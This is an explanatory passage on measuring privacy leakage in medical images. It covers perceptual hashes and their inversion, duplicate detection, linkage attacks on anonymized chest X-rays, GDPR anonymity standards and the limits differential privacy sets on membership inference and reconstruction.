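Mirroring reverses about half of the patterns, so on average the hash of a mirror image is as far from the original's as the hash of an unrelated photograph. A mirrored copy of Anna's X-ray would get the same score as a well-encrypted one, although anyone could read it.

Like SSIM, a perceptual hash distance needs a baseline, so a hospital should compare each protected scan with other patients' originals as well as with its own original. If the distances to the matching originals are consistently smaller or larger than the distances to the others, the protected scans still contain patient-specific information. If there is no consistent difference, the hash distances don't show a connection, but a better method might.

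### What the hash leaves out

The hash keeps 64 of the 1,024 patterns in a 32 by 32 square and records one bit for each. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels in a scan of 512 by 512 shrinks to less than one pixel wide in the first step, so removing it would probably change no bits. A reconstruction could therefore miss Anna's nodule and still have a distance of 0 from her original, which means that a perfect match doesn't show that her diagnosis has leaked.

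Different pictures can also have nearly the same hash. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for training image generators, includes groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differ by only one bit because the pictures have broadly similar colours and layouts.

Scans of the same body part are especially likely to have this problem. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around unrelated photographs, the average distance between them fell from 31.4 bits to 27.4. Two patients' chest X-rays share much more than a border, so their typical distance is probably well below 32. A small distance from Anna's X-ray therefore means little unless it is compared with the typical distance between different patients' X-rays.

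*ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often medical images with identical hashes are nearly identical themselves. The images came from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera. Of 11,581 test images from one source, 1,381 had the same 64-bit hash as a training image. The researchers picked one matching training image for each and compared the pixels. Only 540 of the 1,381 pairs were nearly identical, with a correlation of at least 0.99. Accepting any matching training image raised the count to 799, while processing the original pairs at a higher resolution and with other changes lowered it from 540 to 387. The number of duplicates therefore depended heavily on matching and processing choices unrelated to the patients.

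Their test also showed that a hash can easily miss a copy. Under one rule they tried, two images matched if they differed in at most six bits on both pHash and a second hash. In a check of 50 images, the rule missed every copy that kept only the central 90% of the picture.

### Finding duplicate scans

Perceptual hashes work best as a quick way to find possible duplicates for closer inspection. Researchers need to find duplicates because a model tested on scans it trained on will score better than it would on new scans.

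Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, searched 3,064 MRI slices from 233 recorded patients. They found no exact copies using SHA-256, then shortlisted pairs whose perceptual hashes differed in at most 10 bits or whose thumbnails were strongly correlated. This reduced about 4.69 million pairs to 33,432, which they compared at full resolution using correlation, SSIM and pixel differences.

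Brain scans share a similar layout, so their hash bits are not independent. If they were, a distance of 10 or less would occur by chance in only about one pair in 100 million. The shortlisted pairs therefore needed a closer check, which found very similar neighbouring slices from the same patient. No shortlisted pair from different patients reached a correlation of 0.95 or an SSIM of 0.90.

Even without duplicates, the training and test images could have come from the same people. When Li and Oluwadare allowed slices from the same patient into both groups, the balanced accuracy of four networks rose by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. They could not separate the effect of the patient's identity from that of shared anatomy or scanner settings. Whatever the cause, a search for duplicates would not reveal the connection between the slices.

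Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, searched for duplicates among 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. Their simpler but longer hash shrinks each scan to a cube of 16 by 16 by 16 cells and records whether each cell is brighter than the median, which gives 4,096 bits. They counted two scans as duplicates if at most 100 bits (2.4%) differed.

The standard search found 56,051 duplicate pairs, including 44,727 with identical hashes. Adjusting the method for particular datasets and tracing overlaps by hand added another 62,436, so the standard search had missed more than half of the 118,487 known pairs.

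The researchers also inspected 5,000 pairs by eye, each made up of a scan and its closest candidate.

| Hash distance | Pairs checked | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cut-off of 100 | 1,000 | 989 (99%) |
| Above the cut-off | 4,000 | 974 (24%) |

The 24% applies only to closest candidates, so it would be far lower for random pairs. But it shows why a low distance is much better evidence than a high one. Many of the missed pairs were different reconstructions of the same scan, or images taken at different stages as contrast dye moved through the body. An attacker who obtained one of these would have a picture of the patient's anatomy, even though a high hash distance made the scans seem different.

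### Can the hash itself leak?

Kirchhoff and colleagues have made about 526,000 of their hashes available so that other researchers can check for overlaps without exchanging scans. They call the approach "privacy-conscious", which seems reasonable for their collection because the scans are already public.

A list of perceptual hashes would be riskier for private scans. Anyone with a copy of Anna's scan could compute its hash and look for it in the list. If the list covered only cancer patients, a match would reveal her diagnosis, much like membership inference but without a model to attack. Even a resized or compressed copy of the scan could produce a match, whereas a list of cryptographic hashes would expose her only to someone with an identical file.

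The bits of a 4,096-bit hash, arranged in a 16 × 16 × 16 cube, also form a crude black-and-white picture of the scan. If the scan covers 40 centimetres, each cell is 2.5 centimetres wide, so the picture might show the outline of the body but not a small nodule.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could recover a better picture. Chen and colleagues say a perceptual hash should be one-way, meaning that nobody can recover the content from the hash, but they also name privacy leakage as an unsolved problem.

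Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, found that four common perceptual hashes are vulnerable to inversion. They were concerned about services that let people report intimate images by submitting only a hash, one of which told users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. The researchers produced faces from the hashes of celebrity portraits, often with the right hair colour, hair length and face shape. They conclude that services should treat hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

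Their example pictures are better evidence than their scores. They hashed each original and its reconstruction and calculated the share of matching bits, which averaged 60% to 75% depending on the hash under attack. Unrelated photographs agree on about half of their bits, so a 50% match would not show that half of the image's features had been recovered, as they argue. When they used PDQ, a 256-bit hash, to measure similarity, the averages were only 53% to 61%. Two different portraits might match as closely because faces share a layout, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

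Six months earlier, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* that hashes protect privacy well enough. They tested three of the same hashes on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and varied everyday photographs. The table shows the average SSIM between the originals and their reconstructions.

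| Hash | Length | Digits | Faces | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| PDQ | 256 bits | Not reported | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Madden and colleagues had some success reconstructing digits and faces, mainly from the longest hash, but failed to recover meaningful pictures from hashes of the varied photographs. They argue that digits and faces are easier because they follow a regular pattern that an attacker can learn in advance and use to fill in what the hash leaves out. They say that nobody could match their reconstructed faces to the right people, though they report no test with a face recognition program.

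The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both partly reconstructed faces, and both did best with PhotoDNA, although Hawkes and colleagues judged this by eye. They disagree mainly about what counts as a leak. Hawkes and colleagues count recovering someone's hair colour and face shape, while Madden and colleagues ask whether the picture identifies the person. Hawkes and colleagues tested only faces, so their results don't contradict the failure on varied photographs.

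Neither study tested medical images. A collection of chest X-rays is much more like a collection of portraits than a mixture of everyday photographs, so the reassuring result for diverse images doesn't apply to it. But a 64-bit hash is shorter than any in the table and barely responds to small lesions, so an attacker is unlikely to recover Anna's nodule from it. The hash might still reveal broader characteristics, such as her sex or an enlarged heart. Hawkes and colleagues cite an earlier attack that inferred the type of object in a photograph from its NeuralHash without reconstructing the picture, with up to 52% accuracy for some categories.

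Newer work uses hashes that a neural network learns from data. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) reports reconstructing high-resolution, privacy-sensitive images from such systems. This is a reason for caution about learned hashes, but not evidence about pHash, which is a fixed algorithm with no training data to leak.

Madden and colleagues propose randomly flipping some of a hash's bits to make inversion harder. They report that flipping 10% visibly changed the reconstructed faces but didn't change the average SSIM on the varied photographs. Flipping bits would also interfere with finding duplicates, because a 4,096-bit hash with 10% of its bits flipped would be about 410 bits away from the hash of an exact copy, far beyond the cut-off of 100 that Kirchhoff and colleagues used. Hawkes and colleagues instead recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic technique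 that lets two parties find the hashes they have in common without revealing the others. A match would still reveal that both parties have the same image.

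## How can leakage be tested with attacks instead of similarity scores?

Researchers can attack the protected images and count how often the attack succeeds. The count is informative only if the attacker has had a chance to learn how the protection works. The test also needs a control, to separate the effect of the protection from the effect of processing the image. A 2026 study of chest X-rays included both such attackers and a control. One of the protection methods it tested had earlier seemed to reduce matching almost to chance, but reduced it much less against better-prepared attackers.

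### What to ask of a protected image

If a hospital releases an anonymized version of Anna's chest X-ray, researchers could test whether a diagnostic model detects her nodule in it, whether a matching network links it to an X-ray she had in another year, or whether a search with it retrieves the original X-ray. Unlike similarity scores such as SemSim, each of these tests has a right answer and a success rate expected from chance.

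Whether a correct diagnosis counts as a leak depends on what the protection is meant to hide. When researchers showed restored versions of disguised images to an "examiner" network, a correct diagnosis would have been a leak. But a hospital that publishes anonymized X-rays for research wants a nodule to stay visible and only the link to the patient to disappear. Successful matching of X-rays to patients then measures the leak, and lost diagnostic accuracy measures how much the protection reduces the images' usefulness.

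A fair matching test uses an adaptive attacker, meaning one that has trained on anonymized images. A network trained only on ordinary X-rays may fail on anonymized ones because they look unfamiliar, even if they still contain enough information to recognise the patient.

### The LAPIS test

In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) tested an anonymizer of the same name in this way. LAPIS uses an autoencoder, a network that converts an image into an internal code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Training concentrates the information that distinguishes patients into about 6% of the code. Before Anna's X-ray is released, LAPIS replaces that part of her code with a blend of the same part from two other patients. Copying it from only one patient would give her X-ray that patient's identity.

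Paul and colleagues divided the patients in ChestX-ray14 into three groups with nobody in common.

| Group | Patients | Images | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 18,510 | 67,172 | Train the anonymizer and the attackers |
| Release | 7,588 | 27,962 | Anonymize and attack |
| Test | 4,707 | 16,986 | Check diagnostic models on real X-rays |

If Anna's X-rays were in both the development group and the release group, a network could do well by memorizing what her X-rays look like. Keeping the groups separate means the results apply to new patients.

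Paul and colleagues used three neural networks of different designs as attackers. They trained the networks on pairs of original X-rays, pairs of anonymized ones and mixed pairs, all from the development group, then tested whether the networks could identify which pairs from the release group showed the same patient. They report the best network's performance. They capped the number of pairs per patient so that people with dozens of X-rays would not dominate the result.

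In the control, X-rays passed through the autoencoder without any of the code being replaced. If this alone had stopped the attackers, the protection would have come from rebuilding the images rather than from anonymizing them.

The table shows the results for the two anonymizers, the control and two simpler methods. In cross-study linkage, the attacker has a different X-ray of the patient. In same-image linkage, the attacker has the original of the anonymized image.

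| Released images | AUC, cross-study | AUC, same image | Source found by simple search | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.974 | 0.999 | 100% | 0.812 |
| Autoencoder only (control) | 0.961 | 0.983 | 94.3% | 0.798 |
| Noise added to the code | 0.897 | 0.912 | 71.8% | 0.741 |
| Swap with one other patient | 0.848 | 0.881 | 47.2% | 0.773 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 0.784 | 22.4% | 0.768 |
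| LAPIS | 0.791 | 0.868 | 34.7% | 0.786 |

The control, which rebuilt the X-rays without anonymizing them, lowered the attackers' cross-study AUC only from 0.974 to 0.961. LAPIS lowered it to 0.791, so most of its effect came from the anonymization. The attackers still did far better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5.

Paul and colleagues don't report how many same-patient pairs the attackers could find at a low false positive rate. If the scores for same-patient and different-patient pairs followed bell curves of equal width, attackers with an AUC of 0.791 would find about 3% of same-patient pairs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with about 27% for the control. Real scores may be distributed differently, and patients with unusual anatomy could be much easier to find.

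Some of the matching relied on how the hospital took the X-ray rather than on the patient's body. When the different-patient pairs had similar acquisition settings, the AUC fell to 0.742 for LAPIS and 0.921 for the control. An attacker could use these acquisition clues within one hospital's collection, but they would probably help less with an X-ray from another clinic.

### Why an earlier test gave 0.577

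Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) introduced PriCheXy-Net in *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*. The method warps each X-ray slightly, mainly around the lungs and ribs. They reported that it cut the AUC of a matching attack from 0.818 to 0.577, but Paul and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.826 for the same method.

Paul and colleagues explain the gap by saying that they measured cross-study linkage, while the earlier team measured whether an attacker could match an image to its source. This doesn't fit the 2022 paper, in which each same-patient pair consisted of two different X-rays of one person. For different-patient pairs, Paul and colleagues did use matched patients, while the earlier team used random ones. But matching should make the attacker's task harder, so it can't explain their higher score.

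Differences between the attackers are a better explanation. The 2022 attacker trained on only 10,000 pairs and reached an AUC of 0.818 on untouched X-rays. The same team's earlier matching network, which trained on many more pairs, had reached 0.994, and the best attacker in the LAPIS study reached 0.974. The 2022 attacker also trained only on warped images, but the test had it compare warped images with untouched ones. The attackers in the LAPIS study had trained on such mixed pairs.

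The results still differ after accounting for the attackers' different starting points. PriCheXy-Net removed about three-quarters of the 2022 attacker's advantage over guessing, but less than a third of the newer attackers'.

The old figure is still cited without this context. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026), which proposes a way to protect shared image features, cites the fall from 0.818 to 0.577 shortly after citing 0.994 for unprotected X-rays from the same collection. It doesn't explain why 0.818 differs from 0.994, so a reader could easily conclude that PriCheXy-Net had defeated the stronger attack.

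The gap between LAPIS and PriCheXy-Net is also uncertain. When Packhäuser and colleagues trained their attacker ten times, the AUC for PriCheXy-Net had a standard deviation of 0.040, which is larger than the 0.035 difference Paul and colleagues found between the two methods. The 95% confidence intervals in the Paul study do not overlap (0.778 to 0.804 for LAPIS and 0.812 to 0.840 for PriCheXy-Net), but they only reflect variation in which patients were tested, not variation from retraining the attackers.

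### When the ranking reverses

Although LAPIS protected better against an attacker with a different X-ray of the patient, PriCheXy-Net protected better against one with the original. Paul and colleagues tested the second attack with a search that used only SSIM and correlation, without a trained network. The search ranked the true source first for 34.7% of LAPIS images and 22.4% of PriCheXy-Net images. The matching networks also did better on LAPIS images, with an AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.784 on PriCheXy-Net images.

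SSIM works better for attacks than for measuring privacy, because an attacker searching for the source image only needs it to score higher than the other candidates. The success rate also depends on the number of candidates, which the paper does not state.

The reversal probably comes from what each method changes. LAPIS alters the appearance of an X-ray but largely keeps its geometry, because the shapes of organs matter medically. PriCheXy-Net changes the geometry directly, which makes the image harder to line up with its source.

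The two methods can't be ranked by a single number, because which result matters more depends on the attacker. If Anna's clinic contributed her X-ray to the release and also sent a copy to her insurer, the insurer could use that original to find the information published with the anonymized version. An employer with an X-ray from a later check-up would need cross-study linkage. A hospital worried about the insurer might choose PriCheXy-Net, and one worried about the employer might choose LAPIS.

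One would expect attackers to do better with the original X-ray than with a different X-ray of the same patient, and they did for every method in the study except PriCheXy-Net. For PriCheXy-Net, their AUC was 0.784 with the original and 0.826 with a different X-ray. Paul and colleagues do not explain this, and the lower figure may understate the risk.

### What the protection costs

Paul and colleagues measured the loss in diagnostic performance by training diagnostic models on the released images and testing them on real X-rays from the third group. The average AUC was 0.786 with LAPIS and 0.798 with the control. The difference of 0.012 is within the 0.02 limit they had set in advance.

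That limit leaves out part of the loss. A hospital can't use LAPIS without the autoencoder, so its choice is between 0.812 with the originals and 0.786 with LAPIS, a loss of 0.026. The loss with PriCheXy-Net was 0.044.

The average also hides differences between diseases. For emphysema, LAPIS lowered the AUC by 0.034 compared with the control (confidence interval 0.019 to 0.048), perhaps because its smooth alterations obscure the faint, widespread change in texture that marks the disease. The AUC for hernia fell more, by 0.043, but only 28 test patients had a hernia, so this could be chance.

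Packhäuser and colleagues measured the loss of diagnostic value differently. They gave warped X-rays to a classifier trained on the originals, and its AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.762. This tests whether an existing classifier still works on the altered images, while the LAPIS test checks whether a new one can be trained on them. With the mildest warping, the diagnostic AUC was almost unchanged at 0.804, but the AUC for matching was 0.747, compared with 0.577 under the stronger warping. A comparison between anonymizers can therefore depend on how strongly each one alters the images.

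In *Semantics versus Identity*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted several protections until the same share of attacks succeeded against each, then compared how useful the images were. An attack succeeded if the closest match in a database belonged to the right patient. Their own method hides the regions that identify a patient and uses an image generator to fill them in, guided by medical features from a foundation model.

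| Task, with 10% of attacks succeeding | Originals | Method of Tian and colleagues | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ChestX-ray14 (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.737 | 0.663 |
| Diagnosis, CheXpert (AUC) | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.771 |
| Outlining structures, chest X-rays (Dice) | 0.529 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| Outlining structures, retinal images (Dice) | 0.901 | 0.547 | 0.412 |

The method was the best on every task, but the loss in performance ranged from almost nothing to about half of the original. The CheXpert result alone would give a hospital a very misleading impression.

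The meaning of the 10% varies between rows. The two collections used for outlining had no patient numbers, so Tian and colleagues could not check whether a match was correct. They instead checked whether each protected image's embedding lay within a fixed distance of the original's, using a distance they had set on other collections. This measures whether an image still resembles its source but doesn't show whether a search would find the patient.

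Tian and colleagues attacked the images with a different type of network from the one they used to develop the protections. This helps rule out a method that fools only one network. However, they do not report training the attacker on protected images, and an attacker trained that way might succeed more than 10% of the time.

### A score that needs calibration

A synthetic image has no single source, so researchers have to check whether it resembles any real person's image too closely. The filter that rejected most strangers' X-rays showed that a fixed similarity threshold works badly. *Ensuring data protection for eye images by combining fine-tuned image synthesis* (Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag, 2026) proposes a relative rule, the Cone of Privacy, and applies it to synthetic photographs of the outside of the eye.

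The rule compares the embedding of a synthetic image with those of the real photographs. If the nearest photograph is at distance δ, the image passes when:

distance to the *l*-th nearest photograph ≤ (1 + *r*) × δ

The researchers used *l* = 60 and *r* = 0.17. Suppose the nearest photograph is 0.100 away. If the 60th nearest is 0.115 away, the image passes, because at least 60 photographs are about equally similar to it and none stands out. If the 60th nearest is 0.130 away, the rule flags the image as a risk.

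The researchers calibrated these settings on real photographs, which they rotated, flipped or cropped to find settings that would flag the altered copies. The chosen settings flagged more than 97% of those copies, and also 1,348 of 2,000 synthetic images.

Nobody knows how many of those 1,348 images put anyone's privacy at risk. The calibration used only altered copies, so a rule that flagged every image would have scored 100%. Testing the rule on photographs of people outside the collection would show how often it wrongly flags an image, but the study doesn't report such a test.

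The right settings depend on the dataset and on the network that produces the embeddings. Of the two networks the researchers tried, one was better at detecting flipped copies and the other cropped ones. They conclude that anyone using the score must recalibrate it for each dataset.

They also stress that each person must be equally represented among the real photographs. If Anna had contributed 60 similar pictures of her eye, a copy of one might pass, because the 60 nearest photographs would all be hers. Hospital collections often contain far more images of some patients than of others.

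Another limitation is that the networks were general-purpose and compared broad patterns and pose. Uschmann and colleagues chose them because a network trained to recognise individuals can miss near-copies if it was trained on only a few images of each person. But a synthetic eye could look ordinary overall and still reproduce the fine pattern of one person's iris. The study did not test the images with an iris recognition program, and the researchers acknowledge that the score gives no formal guarantee.

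### Which attacks does the law count?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, whether data are anonymous depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, whether by the data holder or by someone else, taking into account objective factors such as cost. For data to count as anonymous, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains in its draft guidelines, identification does not have to be impossible, but its likelihood must be insignificant in practice.

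A matching test answers only part of this question, because it doesn't show who could obtain a reference image of the patient.

The EDPB interprets the possible means of identification broadly. For example, an organisation that can't run an attack itself might hire someone who can. A law against re-identification usually counts as a legal prohibition, unless there is evidence that the people concerned would ignore it, but a contract that forbids re-identification does not. The EDPB also cautions against relying on a lack of motive, because people sometimes identify others by accident or under outside pressure.

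The draft allows a data holder to start with a simplified assessment, which ignores differences between possible attackers and checks whether identification is possible at all. A test with a strong adaptive attacker suits this step. If the attack works, the holder can then assess which recipients could realistically carry it out. This second step reflects *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a Court of Justice of the EU judgment on pseudonymised data, which the EDPB cites in support of assessing each recipient separately.

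The context that matters in this ruling is who holds the data and what else they can obtain. Uschmann and colleagues argue that their score fits the ruling because it also depends on context, but the score measures only how much an image resembles the photographs in one collection.

The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If some people remain identifiable and the holder does not treat their records separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. Even a low average AUC therefore can't show that a dataset is anonymous. Dodd and colleagues argue that the true positive rate at a low false positive rate fits the GDPR standard, because it focuses on the people an attacker can identify with confidence.

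A favourable result can also become outdated. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the resources that attacks require and recommends repeating the assessment periodically. Anonymous data become personal data again if the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant.

These rules are not final. The public consultation on the draft was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also revising the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, but still had to negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions.

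### What a report should state

In *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) say they know of no standardised method that measures this risk comprehensively. Their procedure grades factors such as how unique the records are, what other data exist, how skilled an attacker might be and how well the organisation protects its systems, but it leaves out attacks on images because of their complexity.

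Readers therefore depend on what each study reports. The EDPB already expects data holders to document how they tested anonymized data. The table compares the two X-ray studies on the points readers need.

| What to report | PriCheXy-Net study (2022) | LAPIS study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | Trained on warped images only | Trained on originals, anonymized images and mixed pairs |
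| Controls | Untouched X-rays | Untouched X-rays and the autoencoder alone |
| Worst case | Average over ten runs of one network | Best of three networks |
| Uncertainty | Spread over ten runs | Confidence intervals based on patients |
| Results for each patient or group | None | None |
| List of attacks not tried | None | None |

The patient-level membership audits showed why a report should include results for each patient. Results for groups also matter because the patients most at risk of a leak may be those it would harm most. In the LAPIS data, only about 43% of patients had more than one X-ray, so the cross-study test doesn't directly measure the risk for the rest. The patients with several X-rays were also sicker, with abnormal findings in 50.0% of their images, compared with 26.7% for the others. Paul and colleagues report this difference but don't break down the attack results by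 disease, sex or age.

A list of untried attacks would help readers tell an attack that failed from one that nobody ran. Paul and colleagues tested only whether attackers could match images. They did not test whether an anonymized X-ray reveals the patient's sex or race, or whether someone could restore the original from it. They also did not try to generate a picture of the patient's face, as Simkó claimed, without sound evidence, to do from pelvic scans. LAPIS also puts information from two other patients into each image. A filter rejects images that look too much like either of them, but the study reports no attempt to identify those patients.

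## What can differential privacy guarantee for medical images?

Differential privacy can guarantee a limit on how much adding one record to the training data changes what anyone could learn from the model, whatever attack they use. The limit depends mainly on a number, ε (epsilon), which the developer chooses. At ε = 1 the guarantee is strong, but at ε = 8, a common choice, it hardly restricts membership inference. In medical imaging, the guarantee usually covers a single image rather than all of a patient's images. Differential privacy also makes models less accurate.

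### The definition

The definition compares two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as Anna's X-ray. Training must involve randomness, so that each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set of possible results S:

Pr[ M(D) is in S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) is in S ] + δ

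The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, as Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) note in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*.

Suppose S contains every model that gives Anna's X-ray a confidence score above 0.9, and training without her X-ray produces such a model 10% of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, training with her X-ray produces one at most 27% of the time, which is 10% multiplied by e^ε (about 2.72). If ε is 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the guarantee sets almost no limit.

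The second number, δ (delta), is loosely the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε. Developers usually set it near one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee doesn't hide anything the model would have learned without Anna, such as what pneumonia looks like.

### Clipping and noise

The standard method changes each step of ordinary training:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one.
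2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every value in the sum, then update the model.

Suppose C is 1 and Anna's gradient is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Tom's gradient, (0.3, 0.4), is short enough to stay as it is. The sum is (0.9, 1.2) with Anna and (0.3, 0.4) without her. Her X-ray can't move the sum by more than 1, however unusual it is. If σ is also 1, the noise typically moves each value by about 1, which makes her contribution hard to detect.

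Each training step leaks a little, so developers track the total with a calculation called a privacy accountant. The simplest method adds the ε values, so two computations with ε = 1 give a total of ε = 2. According to *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a 2026 review of 74 studies, tighter methods give a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps.

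Queries to the finished model use no more of the privacy budget, because the answers depend on the patients' records only through the model. The review explains this correctly but later contradicts itself, warning that repeated queries to a trained model use up the budget. Queries do so only if the system uses the records again to answer them or continues training on the records.

### A guarantee is different from a failed attack

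A proof of differential privacy covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, as the case of NeuraCrypt illustrates. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof assumes an attacker who knows everything except the random noise and whether the record in question was included.

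The proof holds only if the training meets its conditions. In a study of linking X-rays to reports, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used differential privacy to train the final layers of a vision-language model. One version used a loss that compared each example with the others in its batch, so one patient's gradient depended on other patients' data. The researchers acknowledge that the usual argument about clipping doesn't apply in this case.

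Differential privacy also doesn't cover some leaks. When the attacker filtered reports by sex, age band and X-ray view, 22% of the 100 most confident matches between X-rays and reports on MIMIC-CXR were correct with the original public model, compared with 47% after private training and 63% after ordinary training. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which limits the influence of each training record but doesn't prevent a model from matching a new X-ray to its report.

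### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the results that would make the attacker call Anna a member. The probability of such a result is the true positive rate (TPR) if her X-ray was in the training data and the false positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. Therefore:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Swapping the datasets and applying the definition to the results that would make the attacker call her a non-member gives a second limit:

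1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε

No attack can exceed either limit. The table gives the lower of the two for a false positive rate of 0.1% and a δ near zero.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate | Accusations that are right at that rate, if 10% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 69% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99% |

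These limits apply to every record, including the most unusual ones. At ε = 1, no record could have an individual AUC above 0.73, so the near-perfect attacks in the Knolle audit would be impossible against a model with this guarantee.

The figures are upper limits on an attack's success, not predictions. A model trained with ε = 8 may resist every known attack, but the definition of differential privacy alone no longer rules out an almost perfect attack. The review calls budgets of about 5 to 10 the "strong privacy regime", which is hard to reconcile with the last row.

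A typical δ of 6 in a million barely changes the limits in the table. But Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) used a δ of 0.001 for a set of 975 abdominal CT scans, which would raise the limit at ε = 1 from 0.27% to 0.37%.

### One image or one patient?

Differential privacy protects a record, and the developer decides what counts as one. In most imaging studies, a record is a single image. If each patient has only one image, as in the CT dataset, protecting the image also protects the patient, so the guarantee there was "per individual". The same study's chest X-ray dataset had 193,311 images from 45,016 patients, so its guarantee was only "per record".

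Suppose Anna has five X-rays in the training data and ε is 1 for each. Removing them one at a time takes five comparisons, and each can change a probability by a factor of e. Together they can change it by e⁵, so ε is 5 for Anna. The basic rule for *k* images is:

ε for the patient = *k* × ε

δ for the patient = *k* × e^((*k*−1)ε) × δ

If δ is 6 in a million for each image, it is about 1,600 in a million for Anna. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the highest possible true positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 15%.

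Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues published this calculation for their vision-language model. An ε of 1.99 per image became 246.96 for a patient with 124 images, and δ became a number with more than 100 digits. A δ of 1 or more allows any amount of leakage, so they call the patient-level bound vacuous. The collection averages about 3.5 images per patient, and even a patient with four would have an ε of about 8. Patients with so few images may still be safe in practice, but the calculation can't show that they are.

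One solution is to treat each patient as a record. *P3SGD* (2019), a method for pathology images, compares datasets that differ by all of one patient's images. A developer who wants this guarantee must sample and clip each patient's images together. Keeping only one image per patient would also work but would waste data.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends protecting users instead of single images whenever someone can have more than one, but warns that it can be hard to tell whose images are whose. Hospitals can match images to patients by patient number, but some public collections don't include one. For example, VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, has no patient identifiers, so outside developers can't group its images by patient.

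A strict privacy budget for each image can still protect patients who have several images. The 2024 study reached an ε of 0.29 per X-ray. For a patient with four X-rays, that gives an ε of about 1.2 and limits an attack's true positive rate to about 0.3%.

### Can an enormous budget still stop reconstruction?

The definition also limits reconstruction. If S is the set of results from which an attacker could produce a close copy of Anna's X-ray, then:

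chance of success ≤ e^ε × (chance if the model had never seen her X-ray) + δ

An attacker who would otherwise have one chance in a million of reconstructing an image has at most a 0.3% chance under ε = 8. If the chance would otherwise be one in a thousand, perhaps because a typical chest X-ray already counts as a close enough copy, ε = 8 allows almost certain success. The limit therefore depends on how much the attacker already knows and how close the copy must be.

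Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, argue that such worst-case limits are too pessimistic for hospitals. They trained models on a large collection of several kinds of scan (RadImageNet), 10,015 skin images (HAM10000) and a small set of liver scans. They measured outlining with the Dice coefficient and classification with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

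| ε | RadImageNet, MCC | HAM10000, MCC | Liver, Dice | Liver tumour, Dice | Worst-case reconstruction risk | Images recovered by the tested attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.156 | 0.428 | 0.010 | 0–1.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.375 | 0.747 | 0.030 | 0.04–18% | 0% |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 0.700 | 0.428 | 0.791 | 0.056 | 13–74% | 0% |
| 1 billion (1 trillion for RadImageNet) | 0.708 | 0.520 | 0.912 | 0.297 | 100% | 0% |
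| No differential privacy | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.916 | 0.284 | 100% | 100% |

The tested attacker was a dishonest server in federated learning. It altered the network so that the gradient contained a copy of the image, and set the batch size to one. Even training with an ε of a billion, which is too large to give a useful guarantee, stopped this attack with almost no loss of accuracy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent".

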